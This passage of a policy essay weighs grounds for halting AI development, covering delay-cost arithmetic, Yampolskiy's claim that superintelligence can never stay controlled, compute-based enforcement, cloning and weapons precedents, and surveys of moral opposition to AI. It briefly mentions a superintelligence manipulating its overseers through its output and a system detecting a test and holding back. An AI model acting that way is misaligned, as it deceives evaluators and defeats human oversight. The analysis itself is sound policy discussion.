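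The model can also cover options other than running AI or abandoning it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends it to pauses. He corrected a coding error in August 2025, and a pause then turned out to be best in some cases. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers spending on safety instead. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. Someone with a purely person-affecting view could therefore support a large safety programme while opposing a stop.

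### What a year's delay costs

A simpler calculation counts only lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of these deaths, so that delaying it by a year would cost 60 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

60,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075 = 0.75 percentage points

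If superintelligence would prevent only half the deaths, a cut of about 0.38 points would be enough. The required cut would also be smaller if superintelligence gave most people only a few extra years, because the people who die in a typical year are much older on average than those extinction would kill.

Someone who thinks the danger is small must expect a delay to remove a large share of it:

| Risk of extinction without a delay | Share of that risk which a year's delay must remove |
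|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than all of it, so the delay costs more lives than it saves |
| 1% | 75% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.5% |

AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent for existential risk. If the risk is that low, a year-long stop would have to achieve quite a lot to justify its costs. It might do so if companies used the year to learn how to read their models' goals, but probably not if they only stopped training and waited.

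Barnett made a similar calculation for a ten-year pause. He assumed 68 million preventable deaths a year, or 680 million in total, which is about 8.3 per cent of humanity. He assumed the pause would halve a 2 per cent risk of extinction. On these figures, the pause would lead to about eight times as many deaths as it prevented. The critic he was answering largely accepted the arithmetic, but expected a pause to lower the risk by more than one percentage point a year.

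Debating how much a stop would reduce the danger is more useful than another debate about the overall chance of extinction. Two people who both put the danger at 10 per cent can reasonably disagree about a stop if one expects a year of safety research to halve it and the other expects the research to achieve nothing. Few public estimates of the danger include how much a stop would reduce it.

### What people want besides a long life

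Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, had considered only people now alive. He agrees that one should weigh benefits against risks. But he accuses Bostrom of making reckless advice easy to disown, since Bostrom can say he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Bostrom's defence is that philosophers regularly work out the implications of views they don't fully accept. This is reasonable, but policymakers may remember the image of the surgery and forget that he considered only people now alive.

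Häggström also objects that the model measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and thinks they would find the question absurd. He calls it paternalism to impose such a gamble on people for their own good, even if they are confused about their own interests. He would want consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

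People also want their children to outlive them and the world to continue after they die. Bostrom thinks the wishes family members have for each other roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry it for hers. This overlooks the wish for humanity to continue beyond the people now alive. Many people would be horrified to learn that nobody would ever be born again, even if everyone now alive could expect a long and happy life.

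Even a modest concern for the future changes the result greatly, as one of Bostrom's critics pointed out. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would wait nine years and launch at a risk of 32 per cent. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, then by Bostrom's formulas they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 per cent. This small sacrifice halves the risk because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so waiting somewhat too long lowers it only a little.

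Parents often make sacrifices of this size for their children. They don't need to be longtermists to prefer the longer delay, though they may be less willing to make such sacrifices for strangers centuries from now.

### Which inputs decide the verdict

The case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, so the overall risk matters less than the public argument suggests. Someone who cared only about life expectancy would have no reason to wait if nothing could reduce a 50 per cent risk and success would bring centuries of life. But if a year's work could halve a 5 per cent risk, the same person should want the delay, because a reduction of 2.5 percentage points is more than three times the break-even figure.

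If only people now alive count, whether a stop is justified depends mostly on how much risk each year of delay would remove and how far AI would extend life. Even a fairly small danger can justify stopping if AI would mainly make people richer. If AI would defeat ageing, people should accept much more danger, and a long stop makes sense only while safety research is still making rapid progress.

For people who also count future generations, the years lost to a temporary stop hardly matter. They need to know whether a stop would make a catastrophe less likely, and whether an AI that replaced us would be worse than we are. It probably would be, since it would have begun by killing or subduing everyone, but this is a judgement about minds that don't yet exist.

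Soares can therefore defend a long stop on expected value alone if he counts future people and expects a takeover to leave nothing of value. Without those assumptions, he has to show that each year of the stop would prevent more deaths than it caused. An advocate who can't show this, and still thinks the companies should stop, needs a moral premise about consent, loyalty to humankind or the wrongness of making such machines.

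## What each ground forbids and for how long

Soares and Hoel would both refuse a company permission to build a superintelligence today. If the company applied instead to build a conscious machine too weak to harm anyone, Hoel would have a reason to refuse, but Soares would not. Allies can leave such cases out of a petition, but the drafters of a law must specify which machines it covers and when it ends.

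The table applies the main grounds to four machines. The conscious machine has experiences much like a person's, and the medical system only reads X-rays.

| Ground | Superintelligence shown to be safe | Conscious but harmless AI | Narrow medical system | Today's general chatbots | What would lift the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is wrong in itself (Hoel) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Nothing |
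| AI might suffer (Metzinger) | Forbidden if it might be conscious | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if their makers knowingly risk making them conscious | Research that settles what can suffer, or the end of the moratorium in 2050 |
| AI might kill everyone (Soares) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not much more powerful successors | A reliable way to control superintelligence |
| Nobody can ever control superintelligence (Yampolskiy) | Allowed, but he thinks nobody can build one | Allowed | Allowed | Companies must stop training ever more general ones | Nothing, if he is right |
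| Nobody may gamble with humanity without its approval (Häggström) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless the risk is serious | A fair vote, or evidence that the risk is small |
| Several grounds at once (the 2025 statement) | Forbidden until the public wants it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support |

All of these advocates would allow AI that reads X-rays, so an opponent who accuses them of blocking cures has to argue that the cures need general AI. They disagree most about chatbots. Hoel's axiom would require shutting down products that hundreds of millions of people use, whereas Soares would leave those products alone and stop companies from building much stronger ones.

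Schwitzgebel would also object to the conscious machine if its makers had designed it to obey, but not if they had left it free to refuse. Human dignity and loyalty to humankind aren't in the table because neither forbids any of these machines without a forecast of what the machine will do to people.

### A permanent ban from a risk argument

Most people who want to stop AI research because it is dangerous would allow it to resume once the danger had passed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the danger will never pass. "A pause is not enough," he said in a September 2026 interview on The Great Simplification.

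His argument starts from how engineers make ordinary software safe: they predict what could go wrong and test for it. For example, they can check that a flight-booking program never picks a departure after the date the passenger has to arrive. Nobody can write such checks for a machine that discovers new physics, because nobody knows what it will discover. Engineers could try to study the machine in isolation, but they can only learn about it from its output, which it could use to manipulate them.

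Control would also have to last. Yampolskiy compares a superintelligence that never makes a fatal mistake to a perpetual motion machine. If control has the same chance *q* of failing every year, the chance that it holds for *n* years is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If control has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand.

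This assumes that engineers never get any better at it. If the chance of failure started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chances for all future years would add up to only 2 per cent:

0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02

Control could then last forever with a probability of at least 98 per cent, without being perfect in any single year. Yampolskiy therefore has to show that the yearly risk can't fall like this. He expects the gap between machines and humans to keep growing, which would make the risk hard to reduce. But that is a prediction about engineering, and it is much less certain than the law of physics that rules out perpetual motion.

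The same arithmetic applies to Yampolskiy's ban, since every government would have to keep it forever. He says that "not doing things is very easy", which is true for one person but not for every country over a thousand years. One advantage of a ban is that inspectors may discover an illegal project before it produces anything dangerous, whereas there may be no time to respond if a superintelligence escapes control.

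Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban, but he doesn't base it on a moral axiom. He said it would be "wonderful" if the companies found a way to control superintelligent machines, and that this would solve the whole problem. If he is right that a safe superintelligence is impossible, the bill by Sanders and Casar doesn't need an exception for one.

Yampolskiy would allow narrow tools, even extremely powerful ones, such as a model that only predicts how proteins fold. Companies could train such models on data about one problem instead of on everything people have written, and use them to cure diseases.

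### What an inspector could measure

Computing power is the easiest thing to check. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. To reach the threshold, it would need:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

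An inspector who had counted the chips could estimate from the electricity bill whether they had been running that long. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Engineers keep getting the same ability from fewer calculations, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Computing power is an even worse guide to what Hoel and Metzinger object to, since a very large weather model may be neither general nor conscious.

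Testers can also measure what a system can do. A system that writes a working computer virus clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the system may have detected the test and held back. This is a serious problem for Hoel's proposal, which requires companies to prove that a system *cannot* pass general tests. They could probably prove it for an X-ray reader that has never been trained on language, but not for a chatbot that happened to do badly on the tests.

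Nobody can yet measure consciousness. In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with a group of scientists, listed 14 features that leading theories associate with it, such as a central workspace through which specialised parts of a system share information. An inspector could look for these features in a machine's design, but the list is only as reliable as the theories behind it, which conflict. Asking the machine doesn't help, because a chatbot trained on human writing will describe an inner life whether or not it has one. Regulators who adopted Metzinger's moratorium could therefore probably close only the projects that openly aimed at machine consciousness.

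Häggström's condition is easier to check in one respect, since observers already judge whether elections are fair. But a company could try to avoid the vote by claiming that its system posed no serious risk.

For these reasons, a government that wants an enforceable law will probably limit chips and training runs, whichever ground it accepts. Such a law would serve Soares's aims fairly well but Metzinger's much less, because a small network might suffer even if it is far below any limit.

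### Human cloning

The United States considered a similar choice of grounds after scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission what to do about cloning people. In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the members agreed that nobody should try to create a child this way, because the technique still posed unacceptable risks to the child. They disagreed about whether cloning a child would be wrong if it became safe, and called that "for the moment, an open question".

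The commission therefore asked Congress for a prohibition that would expire after three to five years unless Congress decided it was still needed. It wanted the law to leave scientists free to clone animals, cells and human DNA. It thought that in the meantime animal experiments would show how dangerous cloning was, and the public could debate the other questions. On 9 June Clinton thanked the commission and proposed a bill (*Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997).

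The members seem to have chosen safety partly because they could agree on it. Baptist Press, citing the Washington Post, reported that they had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". Pat Mooney, who led the campaign group now called ETC Group, complained that they had avoided the hard ethical questions and had told industry it could go ahead.

Five years later, the President's Council on Bioethics, a new body under Leon Kass, tried to answer those questions. Its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) concluded that cloning to produce children was "not only unsafe but also morally unacceptable". The members worried that parents would treat a cloned child as a manufactured product, that the child would grow up in the shadow of the person who was copied, and that a father who cloned himself would in effect be raising his own twin. All the members who took a position wanted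 a permanent ban. In CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the council's executive director praised this argument because it did not depend on the "constantly changing state of technology".

The council also argued that safety might be a permanent objection. Finding out whether cloning was safe for children would require cloning some, and the first ones would probably die or be badly disabled. The members saw no ethical way to run that experiment. Soares's argument about superintelligence has the same structure, since the decisive test might kill us. A moratorium that lasts until someone proves safety becomes a permanent ban if only a forbidden experiment could prove it.

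Kass had used this reasoning before, in a 1971 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He argued that doctors could not ethically try to produce babies by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), because nobody knew whether the children would be healthy. Doctors in England went ahead, Louise Brown was born healthy in 1978, and millions of IVF children have been born since. Kass's objection was reasonable when he made it, but it no longer held once others had succeeded. The comparison is less comforting for superintelligence, because a failed attempt could kill everyone, while the doctors in 1978 were risking one child's health.

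The council was much more divided over cloning embryos for medical research, which destroys them. Ten members, including Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, wanted a four-year moratorium. Seven, including the philosopher Michael Sandel and the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, wanted to let the research proceed under regulation. An eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*. Some of the ten thought the research could never be ethical and wanted time to persuade the country, while others wanted time to write good rules for it.

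This disagreement about embryos also prevented a ban on cloning children, even though almost everyone supported one. The executive director explained that no bill could pass because one minority in the Senate wanted to allow research cloning and another would block any bill that allowed it. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) still called for a definitive prohibition in the United States.

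Much the same thing happened at the United Nations. Governments had begun work on a binding treaty against cloning children, a practice nobody defended, but many insisted that it cover research cloning too. Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that the countries that wanted a total ban always had more votes than their opponents, but never enough for a binding worldwide treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

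The wording let each side keep its own policy. In the explanations the United Nations published with the vote, Nigeria's representative called human cloning a direct assault on human dignity. South Korea's representative said research cloning would reaffirm human dignity by relieving suffering. Britain's representative blamed the result on governments that would not let other countries permit strictly controlled research.

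The commission argued only from safety, but a binding ban can also rest on dignity. In 1998 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a binding protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol rests openly on human dignity, has no expiry date, and leaves each country to decide about research on embryos. The UN treaty ran into trouble mainly because of how much its advocates tried to forbid, rather than because they appealed to dignity. Hoel's axiom could cause similar trouble for an AI treaty if its supporters refused to back any treaty that left today's chatbots alone.

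### Human-animal hybrids

Hoel wanted governments to treat AI research "like human-animal hybrids". British law permits some research on these hybrids, though his comparison sounds like a call for complete prohibition. Since Parliament amended the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 2008, scientists with a licence may create so-called *human admixed embryos*, for example by putting the nucleus of a human cell into a cow's egg. They may not place such an embryo in a woman or an animal, and they must destroy it after 14 days, or sooner if the first trace of a body axis appears. In May 2008 the House of Commons rejected a complete ban on these embryos by 336 votes to 176, after scientists and patients' groups argued that the research might lead to treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's.

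The US Congress has never banned the creation of human-animal hybrids, although President George W. Bush asked for a ban in his 2006 State of the Union address. Louisiana and Arizona have their own bans. In 2015 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, said it would not pay for experiments that put human stem cells into very early animal embryos, but scientists could still do them with private money. In 2017 a team at the Salk Institute in California reported growing pig embryos that contained a few human cells. In 2024 surgeons in Boston gave a man a kidney from a pig with added human genes.

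Even where revulsion is strong, lawmakers have mostly forbidden the finished hybrid creature and allowed much of the research. A similar AI law would license laboratories to build general machine intelligence but forbid them to release it, which is far less than Hoel asked for. Soares couldn't accept such a law either, because an unreleased superintelligence, unlike a hybrid embryo in a dish, might endanger people outside the laboratory.

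The 14-day limit also shows how a moral objection becomes a rule. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it for human embryos in 1984. Warnock wanted a clear limit, and an inspector can count days, though nobody thinks an embryo's moral standing changes exactly on the fourteenth day. For decades the rule didn't hold scientists back, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. People had defended the limit on moral grounds, but scientific bodies and regulators began to reconsider it once it stood in the way of useful research. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket objection to going further, and in 2024 Britain's own regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

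### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have argued openly about which ground for a ban will last. The usual objection is that machines can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so using these weapons would break the rule of distinction in the laws of war. A similar argument helped ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

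The political scientists Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), warn that the objection that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers may not hold forever, because software might someday recognise a child, as a landmine never will. They think this unlikely, but opponents of a ban already raise the possibility, and campaigners then have to argue about future technology. The objection also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe. A government could accept it and still use the weapons on the high seas, where there are few civilians.

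Rosert and Sauer therefore want campaigners to put human dignity first. They argue that a machine has no conception of what it means to take a life, so it reduces its victim to a data point, and that this wrongs a soldier as much as a civilian. On their view only a human may decide to kill, however accurate machines become. This is a moral axiom, and they recommend it for the same reason Hoel did, that better technology can't refute it. They would still use every other valid argument.

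Rosert and Sauer discuss the objection that the victim is dead either way. They reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary and meaningless, and that a society which leaves killing to machines may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. The claim about norms is a forecast, and it would be wrong if such societies stayed as careful as before. Artillery is a problem for the claim about arbitrary deaths. A gunner who fires at a map reference never sees the people he kills, and few people think that shelling a trench violates dignity in a way that shooting into it doesn't. Rosert and Sauer could answer that a human at least chose that target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. That is a real difference, but it may not justify a ban if the machine would kill fewer people, and villagers near the front might well prefer the more accurate weapon.

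Critics also say that dignity is too vague. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asks what it means to say that these weapons are incompatible with dignity. Rosert and Sauer point out that the laws of war already depend on vague ideas, such as proportionality. Another objection is that the UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which covers the laws of war and not dignity. Rosert and Sauer answer that campaigners can take the matter elsewhere, for instance to the General Assembly.

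Like an argument from dignity, an argument from risk can still hold after targeting improves, provided that it doesn't depend on a defect that engineers are likely to fix. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, separates objections about the law and about human judgement from a third kind, about global stability and the likelihood of war. If autonomous weapons make it easier to start wars, they will still do so when they can recognise every civilian.

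Diplomats have not followed Rosert and Sauer's advice. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts, describes human judgement and control as necessary to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law, including the rule of distinction. It gives ethical considerations only "due regard". If a machine could comply without human control, this reasoning would not justify requiring that control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on weapons that lack such control, and for another on weapons that target people, partly because of the loss of human dignity. But its later appeal to governments, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), began with the danger to civilians.

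The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st without a commitment to binding rules. Countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called a month earlier for negotiations.

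A different ground, or a better argument about dignity, probably would not have changed this result. Most countries already wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia, which are developing the weapons, did not. The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest precedent for the kind of ban Hoel wants. In its preamble, governments declare that using disease as a weapon would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and that no effort should be spared to "minimize this risk". They don't say which reason matters more, so a government could sign for either.

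Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never in any circumstances to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no end date, though a member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Even a weapon whose germ infected only soldiers and died out within a week would be illegal. But the convention doesn't forbid research on dangerous germs. It bans them only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine.

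A rule based on purpose would be much weaker for AI, because almost every AI company can truthfully say its purposes are peaceful. People who fear extinction don't think good intentions will prevent it, so they want to ban the machine itself, whatever its makers intend.

Moral conviction didn't make every country comply with the convention either. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon's advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention provided no inspectors who could check that claim.

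### How far AI resembles these cases

Few people stood to make money from cloned children, which may be why nobody is known to have produced one even where no law forbids it. AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly from general-purpose models. A ban on superintelligence would cost them future profits, but Hoel's axiom would forbid the products they sell now, so they would fight the axiom much harder.

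Governments also gave up biological weapons more readily than they are giving up autonomous weapons, probably because they expected biological weapons to bring less military advantage. AI looks more like autonomous weapons in this respect. Yampolskiy argues that whoever rules China or the United States will lose power if their country builds something more capable than all of humanity. This gives a selfish ruler a reason to stop, which an appeal to the machine's welfare would not, but only if the ruler believes they couldn't control the machine.

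Violations of a ban on AI would be easier to detect than violations of a ban on biological or autonomous weapons, at least for now. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. Friends of Europe's *In banning autonomous weapons, Europe must take the lead* points out that nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. The largest AI training runs need chips and electricity that are much harder to hide. But anyone who steals the finished model can carry it away on a few hard drives, so inspectors would have to act before or during training.

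None of these precedents fully tests Hoel's claim that only a moral axiom will hold. In a full test, the forbidden thing would become safe and extremely useful, and people would have to decide whether to keep forbidding it. Nobody has made human cloning safe or found a peaceful use for a biological weapon. The nearest tests are IVF, which most people accepted once healthy babies were born, and the 14-day limit, which scientists began to question once they could exceed it. Both suggest that moral objections weaken when the benefits become real. The Catholic Church still rejects IVF, so some people do keep an axiom after the danger has gone, but there have been too few of them to keep IVF illegal in most countries. A superintelligence shown to be safe and able to cure cancer would put far more pressure on Hoel's axiom than IVF put on the Church's.

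## Which arguments change minds

Many people who objected to IVF stopped objecting once healthy babies had been born. Psychologists have asked opponents of AI whether they would still object if it turned out to be safe and useful, to find out whether they would change their minds as readily.

The most direct study is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and four other psychologists. The notes to a podcast, *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, list it as a 2026 manuscript under review, so its results may still change. An earlier version reported two studies, and it now has four. The researchers asked representative samples of Americans about uses of AI including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 per cent opposed each use. Most of these opponents were consequence insensitive, meaning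 they said they would keep their objection whatever the benefits.

### How to measure consequence insensitivity

The method comes from research on things people refuse to trade, and one of the AI study's authors, Yoel Inbar, had already used it for genetically modified (GM) food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked Americans whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

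- They do not oppose it.
- It "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was fine.

Anyone who rejected the first statement and accepted the second counted as an absolute opponent. The third statement tests whether the amount matters to people, and the fourth tests whether they think the rule holds everywhere. For comparison, Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about a way of fishing that kills dolphins. Inbar, Scott and Rozin later extended the food survey to Germany and France in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), and their 2019 conference slides show how many people opposed genetically engineered food in each country.

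| Practice | People who opposed it | Opponents who would prohibit it whatever the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| GM food, United States, 2013 | 64% | 71% |
| Fishing that kills dolphins, United States, 2013 | 93% | 77% |
| GM food, United States, later survey | 65% | 81% |
| GM food, Germany | 83% | 87% |
| GM food, France | 91% | 93% |
| Various uses of AI, United States | 6–44% | Most |

Opposition to AI is therefore narrower than opposition to GM food. Even if every opponent had disregarded risks and benefits, they would have been a minority for each use of AI in the study. In another early version, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI did disregard them, but this was not true of the fourth use, apparently chatbots. That is awkward for Hoel, because chatbots are the main product his axiom would forbid.

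The study also concerned using AI, not stopping research on it. Someone may think it wrong to sell computer-generated paintings and have no opinion about superintelligence. Soares would let people keep most of the products in the survey. So the people with the firmest moral objections to AI may not want the same thing as the people who fear extinction.

Consequence insensitivity also doesn't show that someone objects to AI as such. An illustrator whose drawings a company used without permission might want to prohibit AI art no matter how beautiful the results. But she might not object if the company asked her and paid her. Her complaint is about consent, and the survey would count it together with Hoel's.

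### One attitude or many

Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found that a single attitude explained people's answers better than separate opinions about each use of AI. Someone who rejects AI art is more likely than average to reject AI legal advice too, although the two have little in common. Opponents usually gave practical reasons, but the researchers think a general moral feeling lay behind them. Inzlicht wrote "You're watching someone feel" about a person who gives three reasons that each collapse under mild scrutiny, in a summary that Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reposted.

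He may conclude this too quickly. A person who distrusts AI companies would also reject many uses at once, and distrust is partly a prediction about how companies will behave. Having several reasons isn't a sign of bad faith. A tenant may turn down a flat because it is damp, noisy and far from work, and an offer to fix the damp won't change his mind. A general attitude leaves room for judgement. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 587 Americans rated 100 uses of AI, and their ratings varied widely between uses.

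The researchers also analysed moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines treated AI as a moral matter about as much as they did vaccines and GM food, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines are better evidence of how journalists see AI than of how their readers do.

In their last study, the researchers tested what people do. They invited earlier participants back, 75 or 573 days after the survey, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. A person whose moralization score had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less. (If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84 per cent of people.) The survey answers evidently predicted what people did, but a participant who thought that AI grades unfairly would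 also have avoided it, so the task doesn't prove that people refused a tool they believed to be good.

### Whether people mean it

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) doubt that people who call themselves absolute opponents of a practice ignore its consequences. They ask readers whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, but they would say so because it harms children and they can't imagine the benefits.

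Gray and Schein then reanalysed the data on GM food. Among absolute opponents, the more dangerous people thought GM food was, the more they wanted to restrict it. This link was slightly stronger for them than for other opponents (a coefficient of 0.56 against 0.41). Perceived risk also explained about 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. If absolute opponents didn't care about harm, there should have been little or no link.

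Inbar, Scott and Rozin replied in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. They had already given one answer in their original paper, where they suggested that people may believe GM food is dangerous because they dislike it. A correlation can't show whether the dislike or the belief came first. But Gray and Schein's point about imagination still seems right, and it also applies to the superintelligence that nobody doubts is safe, because someone asked about that machine may well answer with a real AI company in mind.

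The wording of a question may affect people's answers as much as their convictions do. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people what would make them change their minds about particular uses of AI. About 53 per cent mentioned how well the system worked, 42 per cent its effects on society and 32 per cent how people would use it. Almost nobody said that nothing would change their mind. This question invites people to name a condition, so it probably makes them look more flexible than they are, just as the phrase "no matter how great the benefits" makes them look more rigid.

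Surveys about weapons have the same difficulty. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking, for example, whether using them is morally unacceptable. A person who expects these weapons to kill more civilians could easily say yes. The researchers acknowledge that a survey would have to vary the weapons' expected performance to test objections of that kind.

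### Changing the benefits instead of asking about them

Many scholars believe a taboo has kept governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), a real taboo shouldn't weaken much when the costs and benefits change. The political scientists Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by telling Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. They gave different groups different estimates of how likely each kind of missile was to work.

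Press and colleagues asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them largely by military usefulness. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 56 per cent preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 per cent did if it would kill two million.

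Some people may still object on principle. About half of the people in the Syrian case preferred the conventional strike even though it was much less likely to work. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which uses variations of the Iranian case, finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons and stresses how much depends on the situation and the person. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay, criticises the theory behind these surveys but calls their evidence impressive. Americans might also decide differently in a real war. Still, the experiments show that many people who dislike a weapon will accept its use if the benefit is large enough, which is a threshold view rather than an absolute axiom.

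*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a working paper in which Simon Friis and James Riley did something similar with jobs. They asked Americans which of 940 occupations AI should be allowed to take over. People supported automating about 30 per cent of the occupations with AI as it was at the time. When they were told to imagine an AI that did the work better and more cheaply, the share rose to about 58 per cent. For about 12 per cent of occupations, including therapists and clergy, people found automation morally repugnant however well it worked.

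This suggests that most resistance to AI at work would weaken as AI improved, but a smaller part would remain. That part is less like Hoel's axiom than like Weizenbaum's axiom against computer therapists, because people objected to AI having certain roles, not to its existence.

An even better test would make people pay to oppose AI. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a registered experiment, starts with a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against AI in the participant's field. Participants earn a bonus of 75 cents if they leave the donation alone, 50 cents if they raise or lower it by half, and nothing if they double or cancel it. An opponent who doubles the donation therefore gives up real money, but only 75 cents.

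### What the polls ask

Polls about superintelligence find more opposition than the surveys about everyday uses, but they seldom separate moral objections from fears of existential risk. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop it as fast as possible. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would not. Only the second group might agree with Hoel, and even some of them may object because they doubt that anyone could ever prove it safe.

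A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, which ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, is more useful because it asked about two different laws. About 87 per cent favoured making developers prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. At least 27 per cent of the public must therefore have supported the first law without supporting the second:

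87 − 60 = 27

A demand with a safety condition attracted many people whom an outright ban did not. But in a poll, most of the public supported the unconditional ban too.

Support also depends on what the alternative is. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But somebody who wants a law against leaking medical records could choose the rules without wanting to stop AI development. None of these questions mentioned a benefit respondents would lose, such as a cure for a parent's illness. The experiments on nuclear weapons suggest that mentioning one would reduce support.

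### Extinction messages and moral messages

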